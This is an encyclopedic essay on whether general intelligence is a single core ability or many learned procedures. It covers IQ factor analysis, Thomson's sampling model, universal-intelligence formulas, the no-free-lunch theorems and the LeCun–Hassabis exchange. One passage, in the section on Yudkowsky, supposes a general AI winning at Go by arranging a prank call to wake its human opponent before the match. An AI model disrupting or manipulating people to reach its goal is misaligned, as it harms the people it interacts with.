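# Is Intelligence One General Ability or a Stock of Learned Procedures?

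## What the dispute is about

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists use the term "general intelligence" for whatever lets one mind do well at many different kinds of problem. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and humans learn a far wider range of tasks than any other animal. Researchers have argued for more than a century over why. Some think that a single mechanism, or a small set of them, is mainly responsible for solving problems of every kind. This reference calls such a mechanism a core ability. Others think that people mostly apply a great many learned procedures. Still others think that "general intelligence" is only a label for a group of abilities that a society happens to value.

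Suppose a woman who has never played bridge joins three friends who have played for years. In bridge, two pairs of partners bid for the right to name the trump suit, and the winning pair must take as many tricks as it promised. By the end of the evening she bids sensibly and has begun to count the trumps that haven't been played. A believer in a core ability will say that she is good at seeing relations and planning ahead in anything, and will expect her to learn new software just as quickly. A believer in learned procedures will ask what she played before. If she grew up playing whist, she already knew how to follow suit and when to hold back an ace, and only had to learn the bidding. A psychologist who works with test scores may leave the mechanism open and predict that she probably has a better vocabulary than most people. Someone who doubts the category of intelligence itself will ask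 why her friends see quickness at cards as a sign of intelligence, but not quickness at calming a frightened horse.

The evidence from actual bridge players fits more than one of these readings. *The Game of Bridge as an Exercise in Working Memory and Reasoning* compared 50 players with 50 non-players, all aged 55 to 91. The players did better on reasoning and on working memory (holding information in mind while using it), but no better on vocabulary or reaction time. Years of bridge may have trained the abilities that the game uses, or people who already had those abilities may have been more likely to take up bridge and keep playing. The vocabulary result slightly favours specific practice, because a general advantage should have shown up there too, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

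### Three things with one name

School psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a trait that some pupils have more of than others and that IQ tests estimate. Biologists who compare species use it to mean a capacity that humans have and chimpanzees lack, or have much less of. Beavers are born to build dams and bees to build hives, while people can learn to build both. Engineers use it to mean a property they would like a machine to have.

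The trait and the capacity are easy to confuse, and a comparison with flight helps to distinguish them. Someone who wants to build the first aeroplane needs to know how birds stay in the air at all. Suppose she instead times a few hundred pigeons, records how tightly each one turns, and finds that the fast ones also tend to turn well. She could combine these measurements into an overall flying score and use it to predict races, but she would learn nothing about lift from it. All the pigeons have wings, so wings explain none of the differences between them, and whatever does explain those differences (perhaps age or illness) may have little to do with how flight works.

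If all people had exactly the same capacity to learn, no test could rank them by it, but they would still learn far more than chimpanzees do. Differences in IQ are therefore at best indirect evidence about what separates humans from other apes. A trait that varies between people and helps with many kinds of task is a reasonable candidate for one that grew during human evolution, but it would take a separate argument to show that it did.

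Researchers do not even agree on what general intelligence means for machines. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sorted definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a taxonomy and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes no claim about mechanism and defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, explicitly not as a unified capacity. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not meet this definition however well it plays, because it can plan only over legal moves on a Go board. A machine could meet the definition while far surpassing people at some tasks and making mistakes at others that few people would make. Breadth also does not imply human-level ability, since a machine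 could in principle learn any number of fields and be worse than a competent person in every one.

### Knowledge and ability

Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts, such as the capital of a country or the number of cards in a suit. Procedural knowledge is learned knowledge of how to do something, such as long division or checking a proof. A bridge player who can recite the rules has declarative knowledge of the game. If she can also keep count of the trumps without thinking about it, she has procedural knowledge too, though she may be unable to explain how she does it.

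Practice makes a procedure fast, but it can also make it rigid. *Expertise as mental set* recounts a 1989 finding by Frensch and Sternberg that expert bridge players had more trouble than novices in adapting to a changed bidding procedure, probably because the experts' bidding had become routine and the routine no longer fitted. This result is hard to explain on a simple version of the core-ability view, since the experts should have been at least as able as the novices and also had more experience. It is consistent with a more careful version, in which ability and habit both contribute to performance and the experts' habits got in the way here.

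The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed a different division in 1943, between fluid and crystallised ability. He described fluid ability as a general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field" that originally required fluid ability but no longer do. Every intelligence test measures a mixture of the two. Cattell thought that fluid ability predominates in children and that adults reach their best performances through crystallised ability.

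*The effects of age and expertise on memory* reports that older bridge experts recalled more cards than young novices when the task resembled bridge, but remembered less when knowledge of bridge was irrelevant. In Cattell's terms, the older players had kept and added to what they had learned, while their ability to deal with unfamiliar material had declined. Because the groups differed in both age and expertise, the comparison illustrates this distinction but does not prove it.

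Cattell may not have been the first to draw this distinction. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, read the letters between Cattell and the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, and concluded that Cattell had taken over Hebb's two types of intelligence, A and B, and renamed them. Hebb came to the subject through patients whose surgeons had removed brain tissue to stop epileptic seizures. One of them, R.M., had an operation on his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30 he scored well above average on language tests and below average on a group of tests that included mazes and block patterns, and he failed one test completely. Hebb accepted that an overall level of intelligence is a useful idea for a growing child, whose abilities mature at about the same rate. He considered it useless for a patient like R.M., whose abilities were at very different levels even though such abilities are correlated across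 a population.

The distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge overlaps with the one between crystallised and fluid intelligence, but they are not the same. Vocabulary is declarative and long division is procedural, yet both are crystallised. The dispute is about fluid intelligence. Those who believe in a core ability think fluid intelligence is that ability, applied to material that no one has taught. Others suspect that it also consists of learned procedures, such as trying a simpler case first or checking one feature at a time, which people have picked up so early and use so widely that they no longer look learned.

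### Correlation and the general factor

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together, 0 means no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to build a theory on such numbers. He tested 123 people, including the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire and 33 boys at an expensive preparatory school. For the preparatory school boys, he had examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics and a ranking in music, and he measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear on a single-stringed instrument. All fifteen correlations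 among these six measures were positive. The lowest was 0.40, between music and pitch, and the highest was 0.83, between classics and French. The boys' music ranking correlated more strongly with their classics results (0.63) than with their ear for pitch.

Marks in French and English correlated at 0.67. The share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, so English marks account for about 45% of the variation in French marks (0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45), and other things account for more than half. Suppose that both subjects were marked on the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Boys who scored 115 in English would then average about 110 in French, though individual boys would score well above or below that.

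Psychologists call the pattern of positive correlations among different mental tests the positive manifold. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, count it among the most replicated findings in psychology. However, *g versus c* notes that tables of correlations between single test items often contain low, zero or negative values, and suggests some leniency towards these exceptions.

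Factor analysis summarises a table of correlations using a smaller number of quantities called factors. The general factor, or *g*, summarises what all the tests in a set have in common across the people who took them. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor. The table below uses invented loadings for four tests and assumes that they have only one factor in common.

| Test | Loading | Correlation with vocabulary | Correlation with arithmetic | Correlation with digit memory | Share of variance due to the factor |
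|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 | 36% |
| Digit memory | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 25% |

Each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings. Reasoning and vocabulary correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and arithmetic and digit memory at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The last column shows the squared loadings. Their average, 43.5%, is the share of the total variance that the factor accounts for. The remaining 56.5% is specific to the individual tests, and part of it is measurement error. In real test batteries, *g* typically accounts for a similar share, 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

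A researcher has only the correlations and must work back to the loadings. With three tests, the square of reasoning's loading is its correlation with vocabulary times its correlation with arithmetic, divided by the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Any other two tests in the table give the same answer for reasoning, because a single factor produced all the numbers. Real data fit less exactly. The same calculation for classics in Spearman's school gives 0.97, 0.87 or 0.85, depending on which two of French, English and mathematics are used. Researchers therefore use a computer program to find the loadings that reproduce the whole table as closely as possible, and they often need further factors for tests that resemble each other.

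None of this arithmetic identifies a cause. Schmank and colleagues point out that *g* follows mathematically from the positive manifold but is not a necessary explanation of it. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives the example of arm strength and leg strength, which go together for several ordinary reasons. Age weakens all the muscles, testosterone builds them all up, and athletes tend to train all of them. A factor analysis of weightlifting results would find a general factor of strength but could not show which of these reasons produced it. *g* also describes differences within a group, not the workings of any one person's mind. In a group of identical people it would vanish, though each of them could still reason.

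### The four views

The core-ability view is that a person or a machine relies mainly on one mechanism, or a small set of mechanisms, to solve problems of any kind. The psychometric view is that people really differ along a general dimension that tests can measure, whether that dimension has one cause or many. The learned-procedures view is that intelligence consists mostly of a large stock of procedural knowledge, which people acquire piece by piece, much of it from other people. The social-construct view is that "general intelligence" is a category societies have put together from the abilities they prize, and that treating it as a thing with causal powers is a mistake, which philosophers call reification.

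## The view that one core ability solves problems of every kind

Believers in a core ability have to explain how one mechanism could help with both sailing a ship and forging an anvil, which appear to have nothing in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks such tasks do have something in common, but that it is hard to see. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about brains would notice that skill with a spear does not make a man skilled with a sword, and would conclude that these are separate talents. He would not notice that spearmen and swordsmen both correct their movements while making them, or that captains and smiths both build long plans out of short routines. If certain parts of the brain handle this correction and planning, a species in which those parts are larger or work better will be better at all four activities.

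Yudkowsky calls this picture of the brain a deliberate oversimplification. More precisely, he claims that humans have some new mental algorithms, some improved old ones and more brain to run them on, though he does not claim to know how many new or improved algorithms there are. Together these do work that a great many problems require, which he thinks explains why people outdo other apes at so many activities for which evolution prepared neither.

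In his best-known illustration, Yudkowsky imagines an engineer who proposes a machine that can drive blue cars but not red ones, because the two look different and a blue-car specialist would be more efficient. But nobody can list in advance every road surface and junction that a blue car will meet. A machine that can handle whatever it meets will also be able to drive a red car, unless the engineer adds something to stop it. Yudkowsky suspects that many tasks that look unrelated are more alike than we think.

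He does not think this is true of every task. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a short program can play it perfectly and do nothing else. Superhuman Go did not require general AI either, though some people had seriously predicted that it would. There are also problems that no general mind can solve. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of fixed length, and a good one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If someone hashes a long random text and stores the original in a trivial program, the program can output the text that produced the hash, which even the most intelligent being in the universe could not do without looking inside the program.

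Many positions are possible between these extremes, and Yudkowsky argues for leaning toward shared mechanisms. Learning about the brain has already revealed some that people had not suspected. If further discoveries will probably push us in the same direction, we should already believe in more shared mechanisms than we can currently identify. This argument assumes that neuroscience will mostly find common mechanisms. It has also found separate ones, and patients like Hebb's R.M., whose abilities were very uneven after surgery, should make us lean more toward separate mechanisms.

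Yudkowsky also counts planning across fields as part of general intelligence. AlphaGo can try to win only by placing stones. A general AI with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that humans need sleep and that telephones wake them, and arrange a prank call the night before the match. To make this plan work, it would have to understand both phones and people.

### Is it all or nothing?

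Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. His main analogy is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Quite simple sets of rules can have this property, but a system that only just misses it is far more limited. He also points to probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements lead to a single correct way of reasoning under uncertainty, and suggests that there may likewise be only one way to be a general thinker.

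Ruthenis thinks that humans have general intelligence because they can model any mathematical object and can treat a complicated one as a simpler whole. For example, they can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. Each whole follows its own rules, so someone who has mastered grammar still has to learn how plots work. Any mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it must rely on such summaries, and it cannot know in advance what the next one will be like. He concludes that a mind has to be able to model anything. He does not see limited memory as much of a problem, since people can use pen and paper.

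He adds that the mechanism could exist for a long time before it had much effect, because it might have little computing power or because habits and instincts might usually override it. Humans with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built cities.

This qualification makes the claim more plausible but much harder to test, because a system with a weak core would behave almost exactly like a system with none. Ruthenis ran into this problem with language models. If the user defines "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, a model answers 2, though that variable almost certainly never appeared in its training data. Ruthenis sees this as filling in a template learned in training, and he thinks the models he was writing about did everything this way. In Cattell's terms, they had a lot of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence. But he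 admits that it is very hard to find a problem for which such a model has no template.

The analogy with Turing-completeness also has a gap. Apart from its finite memory, a laptop is Turing-complete, but it solves nothing without software. In a comment under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis explained that he means a planning algorithm that requires Turing-completeness and inherits its all-or-nothing character. But requiring an all-or-nothing property doesn't make the algorithm itself all-or-nothing. Surgeons, for example, need a licence, which they either have or don't, yet licensed surgeons still differ in skill by degrees.

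### Could a pile of heuristics do the same?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the view, which many people have put to him, that humans simply learn a huge number of specialised rules of thumb by trial and error and by copying each other. He gives the example of a man named Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype office, dealing with neighbours who complained about a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth says people can hand Benito almost any problem and he will work out what to do.

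Wentworth argues that the world is high-dimensional, meaning that situations differ in a great many ways at once. Even 30 yes-or-no features allow about 1.07 billion combinations, and someone who met a new one every second would need 34 years to see them all. Real situations have far more features. Since people often manage an unfamiliar task after a few attempts, they cannot be learning what to do in each situation separately.

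Wentworth also points out that researchers already know some general methods for producing heuristics. A common one in computer science is to drop some of a problem's rules, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the original. For example, a route planner can measure distances in a straight line, as if there were no buildings, and then try the most promising roads first. Wentworth thinks the known methods prove that methods this general exist, but he does not think they are the whole of general intelligence.

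One objection is that people learn most of their heuristics from earlier generations and so do not have to search for them. Wentworth replies that the same puzzle then applies to the society, which could not have found its techniques by trying everything either. This reply is fair, but it weakens the case for a core ability in individuals, because the efficiency could come from the way many people share and select ideas.

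Wentworth's argument also works better against narrow heuristics than against broad ones. It is a strong case against the view that a mind stores a separate answer for each situation, but hardly anyone holds that view. Long division is a single procedure that handles every pair of numbers. A few thousand procedures that broad could cover an enormous number of situations, including many new ones.

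### A formula for generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, approached generality from the other end and tried to measure it without saying how it works. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared definitions by psychologists and reduced them to an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

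- π is the agent, described by how it chooses each action given everything it has observed and done so far.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A maze or a game of chess could be one. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
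- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

In an invented case with only three environments, the shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, which gives weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An all-rounder that earns half the possible reward in each environment scores about 0.079. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores only about 0.001, but one that succeeds only in the simplest environment scores 0.125, more than the all-rounder. The formula therefore favours breadth but also success in simple environments, and the choice of reference computer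 affects which environments count as simple.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting those environments by simplicity. The measure is also awkward to turn into a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it can only be approached in the limit.

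Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever these are, so a vast stock of procedures could in principle score highly on their formula. The formula therefore doesn't support the idea of a core ability, although it is sometimes thought to. Their discussion of time comes closer to the core-ability view. An agent may solve a hard problem immediately only because it has experience of it, or eventually only because it is patient enough to try millions of answers. They conclude that intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

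### Intelligence as a useful bundle

Scott Alexander defends a much weaker view in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He thinks most concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for saying he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. The concept doesn't help us decide whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more and box worse. If arm strength, grip strength and success in fights were uncorrelated, we should stop talking about strength.

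Intelligence does well by this standard. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, and 0.76 between the grip strengths of people's two hands. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks people are right to be surprised both that the best player in the world scored no higher than some professors at the local university and that a man who stood out only for chess was still in the top 1%.

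This claim is modest enough to be hard to refute, and it is compatible with one mechanism, many mechanisms, or an explanation based on health and schooling. Alexander also says that a brain is a network with a mildly clever arrangement that lets it learn all sorts of things, and that larger networks with more training data do better at most of them. That is a claim about mechanism, which a believer in a core ability could accept, but the correlations alone do not support it.

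### LeCun, Hassabis and the illusion of generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, saying that playing it well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves and that people lack the memory to do this. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that every finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that the brain is approximately a Turing machine and that its architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that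 brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment, from the ability to adapt to any computable task, which they take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence. They deny that humans have either. They argue that even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, which they doubt, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people don't notice this because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but a program that plays far better is not hard to write, so on their account he is good at chess only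 by human standards.

They propose that AI researchers should aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning the ability to learn to surpass humans at anything humans do and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. They expect specialized systems to perform better in practice, because a system with limited energy and computing power can devote more of both to one task if it does not have to perform others. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they doubt that a machine that also folded laundry would match it.

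Hassabis's argument has the same weakness as Ruthenis's. A system that can carry out any procedure may still be unable to find the right one, and "enough time and memory" may be more than the universe contains. But the reply by Goldfeder and colleagues depends on counting all possible problems, most of which nobody has ever had.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about learning. Suppose, for example, that an island has three kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, which gives eight possible combinations. A forager has found out that two of the kinds are edible. Two of the eight combinations fit what she knows, one in which the third kind is edible and one in which it is poisonous. If all eight were equally likely to begin with, she has a 50% chance of guessing correctly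 about the third kind, whatever method she uses. David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner correctly classifies 50% of the cases it has not seen.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) presents another version, which does not involve averages, for learners that look for patterns in a stream of ones and zeros. Every learner fails on some task that another learner can master, and for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything it can and more, so no machine can be the best possible learner. This limit leaves open how good a learner can be at the problems that actually arise.

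Wolpert's version depends on treating all possible problems as equally likely. Chollet, an AI researcher, had cited the theorem as proof that there is no general intelligence. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds that someone who thought every sequence of heads and tails was equally likely would still give tails a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession instead updates the estimate after each toss. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) of coming up heads, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule initially favors neither side. If the coin is fair, the estimate soon settles near 50%, and the predictions are only slightly worse overall than if the coin had been assumed fair from the start.

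Yudkowsky uses the coin to rank methods by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias but bad for most others. Laplace's rule is nearly as good for that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it works for any other fixed bias. A person can also notice that heads-tails-tails is repeating and predict each toss almost with certainty, whereas Laplace's rule would eventually just give heads a one-in-three chance on every toss. Solomonoff induction ranks above all of these, though it is a theoretical method that no real computer can run in full. It gives more weight to patterns that shorter programs can generate, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does with environments. All these methods perform equally well on average over all conceivable sequences, but their performance differs in a world with patterns.

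Other researchers have strengthened this argument. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that there is a free lunch if simpler problems are more likely than complex ones, though the algorithms with the best guarantees are again computable only in the limit. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string of bits can produce that string is at most about 1 in 524,000. Yet in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by a wide margin. They also took tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, and turned them into images for networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks learned from these images, and the researchers proved upper limits on their error rates that were well below the error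 rate of random guessing.

This shows that one kind of learner can make some progress on very different data, but not that it would do as well as a specialist, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues care about. A regular world also doesn't guarantee that one method will be enough. The world could have a hundred unrelated regularities that each require a different method, and a mind that dealt with them well would then look a lot like Wentworth's pile of heuristics.

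### A disagreement about facts or about a word?

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts they mention. Both accept that no finite mind can learn everything, that people learn a great range of things, and that computers play chess better than people do. LeCun calls people specialised because he compares what they can learn with everything that is logically possible, while Hassabis calls them general because of achievements such as science and aeroplanes. To that extent they disagree about a word. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this complaint and reply that words matter when a whole field is choosing its goal, because researchers who think of humans as general will set out to copy humans. That may be a good reason to change the word, but it does not make the dispute factual.

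A factual disagreement about how much different tasks have in common underlies the dispute. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that otherwise the tasks compete for the same resources and performance on them suffers. They also expect that fast adaptation will need a variety of models, since the brain itself is "a system of systems". Yudkowsky expects far more pairs of tasks than they do to have much in common, like red cars and blue cars.

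One can also agree with LeCun that what people end up knowing is specialised, and with Yudkowsky that the way they learn it is general. Quintin Pope, who criticises Yudkowsky on other points, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that humans are not fully general, but that evolution gave them a general learning process with a bias towards what helped their ancestors survive. He compares it to the transformer, a type of neural network built for language that later learned to recognise images, process audio and play games with almost no changes.

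Measuring speed of learning, as Goldfeder and colleagues want to do, could help settle the factual part of the question. If people or machines that learn one unfamiliar task quickly also learn unrelated ones quickly, even after allowing for what they already knew, that would be evidence for a core ability. It would not be proof, because learning speeds could be correlated for several separate reasons, as arm strength and leg strength are.

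## Whether the general factor in mental tests has one cause or many

Spearman thought his schoolboys' marks went together because each boy had a certain amount of what he called mental energy, which helped him in every subject. Each subject also needed a special ability of its own. If he was right, marks in different subjects should be unrelated among boys with the same general ability. Larger sets of tests soon proved this wrong. For example, people with the same general ability who do well on one spatial puzzle still tend to do well on the next. Spearman's successors kept the general factor and added narrower factors for groups of similar tests, and hardly anyone now defends his original theory.

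Many psychologists think *g* reflects a single property of the brain. Arthur Jensen, its best-known modern defender, suggested this property was speed or efficiency. Others think many separate causes produce the correlations between test scores.

### The case for a single cause

Some test designers have tried to avoid a general factor (*g*), but their tests produced one anyway. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, describes several cases. The psychologists who revised the Woodcock-Johnson test in 1989 regarded *g* as a statistical artefact and meant to measure nine broad abilities. All the correlations among their 29 subtests were still positive, though the lowest was only 0.046. When John Carroll reanalysed the results, the general factor accounted for 59% of the variance the subtests shared, more than nine narrower factors combined.

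J.P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of his correlations between tests were indistinguishable from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, and correlations look weaker in a group whose members are similar in ability. A 1988 reanalysis corrected for this and other distortions, and every correlation came out positive.

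Jean Piaget's tasks are a better test, because he designed them to study how children's reasoning develops rather than to compare them with one another. In a 1985 study, 150 children attempted 27 of these tasks. Their scores showed a strong general factor and correlated highly with their IQs and school achievement. Dalliard acknowledges that the correlations were exaggerated because the sample included unusually many children with mild intellectual disabilities.

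Different test batteries also yield much the same general factor. In a Minnesota study, twins who had grown up apart and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues calculated *g* separately from each battery and, Dalliard reports, found the three factors statistically indistinguishable. They later obtained the same result from five batteries in another sample. *g* therefore probably does not depend much on which tests a designer chooses.

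There is physical evidence too. People with higher *g* tend to have larger brains, more grey and white matter, and nerves that conduct signals faster, though these correlations are small to moderate. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, puts the correlation with brain size at about 0.4 in adults, or 16% of the variance. Researchers have proposed brain size, processing speed, working memory and several other things as the single cause of *g*. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues noted in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that none had been generally accepted.

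### A pool of independent elements

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that scores could correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general factor behind them. In the later version of his theory, the mind contains a very large number of elements, which he called bonds. They might be genes, pieces of information, practised skills or small habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

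Suppose there are 10,000 independent elements, that people vary equally in each, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. A reasoning test uses 64% of them and a vocabulary test uses 49%. If each test's selection is random, they will have about 64% × 49% of the pool in common, or 3,136 elements. Their correlation is 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56. More generally, if two tests use shares *p* and *q* of *N* elements, the expected correlation is:

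r = pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

The size of the pool cancels out of the formula. If an arithmetic test uses 36% of the elements and a digit-memory test uses 25%, the formula gives exactly the correlations that a single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would produce. Yet only about 282 of the 10,000 elements are common to all four tests. They account for about 4% of the variance in reasoning and 11% in digit memory, so they are hardly a dominant common cause.

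Thomson originally drew a fixed number of elements for each test, whereas this calculation gives every element a separate chance of being selected. The statistician Cosma Shalizi says in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that the two methods give much the same result when the pool is large.

The agreement between batteries doesn't count against sampling if the selections are random. Dalliard thinks it does, because each battery's *g* should reflect only the elements that its own tests use. But the formula for the correlation between two tests is the same whether they come from one battery or two, so a researcher who repeated Johnson's analysis in Thomson's imaginary world would also find a single *g*. Even people's simple total scores on two batteries would correlate at 0.91 if each battery had ten tests and each test used half the pool. The batteries would disagree substantially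 only if they drew on different parts of the pool.

Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted Thomson's model to test scores. In *Measuring mental capacity*, they describe it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, though the two have very different implications for how the brain works.

Jensen also objected that repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards must use many of the same elements, yet these tests correlate less strongly than vocabulary does with block design, in which people copy patterns using coloured blocks. Another objection was that Raven's matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, have some of the highest loadings on *g* although they require almost no knowledge. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are not sure that such comparisons are robust, and they think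 Raven's matrices have high loadings because solving them takes several abilities. But a supporter of sampling theory can explain almost any correlation by assuming the right amount of overlap, so the theory is hard to refute until someone identifies the elements independently.

Tredoux complains that Thomson assumed what he was supposed to explain. Since any element can help with any test, Tredoux argues, each is already a small piece of general ability, and the shares *p* and *q* are just loadings under another name. Tredoux also points out that hard problems often require steps in a particular order, so applying more elements is not enough, and something has to organise the work. This is a good objection to sampling as a theory of how people think, although Thomson never worked out such a theory. The complaint about small pieces of general ability is weaker, because if there are thousands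 of independent pieces, an injury or a course of training could affect some of them and leave the rest alone.

### Shalizi and Dalliard

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) uses Thomson's idea to attack the usual evidence for a single cause. Any table of positive correlations yields a general factor, and Shalizi shows that this factor can account for much of the variance even when the correlations are random. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, and for 29% when he kept all the correlations below 0.5.

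He then simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Of these, 500 were available to every test, and each of the rest was specific to one test. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests, but a general factor described 48% of the variance, and by a standard statistical check, no further factors were needed. That percentage was higher than the average over a thousand repetitions, which was 29%.

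Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is. He accepts that *g* could still have a single cause. He also admits that his simulation produces a neater general factor than real tests do, since real batteries such as the Wechsler IQ tests fail a check that his simulated battery passed.

In an essay replying to Shalizi, Dalliard accuses him of three errors. Shalizi says that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. The Woodcock-Johnson and Piagetian results show that this is wrong, or at least not the whole explanation. Shalizi also says that nobody has made a case for *g* except through factor analysis. Dalliard rightly answers that Jensen filled most of a long book with other evidence, much of it about genes and the brain. But most of that evidence is compatible with many causes. A larger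 brain, for instance, could improve thousands of separate elements.

Finally, Dalliard accuses Shalizi of confusing whether *g* exists with what it is made of. Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, but people really differ in height, and natural selection can act on it. So even if Thomson was right, people would still differ in general intelligence.

The reply works, but it changes what *g* has to be. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues compared two ways of understanding a factor. It can be a common cause, like the temperature that makes several thermometers agree, or an index, like an economic index that summarises how companies are doing without causing their success. Height is like the index, because being tall does not make anyone's legs longer. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, also include a model in which *g* is formed from 20 subtests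 instead of causing scores on them. An index is enough for the psychometric view, which is only that people differ along a general dimension, but not for someone who wants to use *g* as evidence for a core ability.

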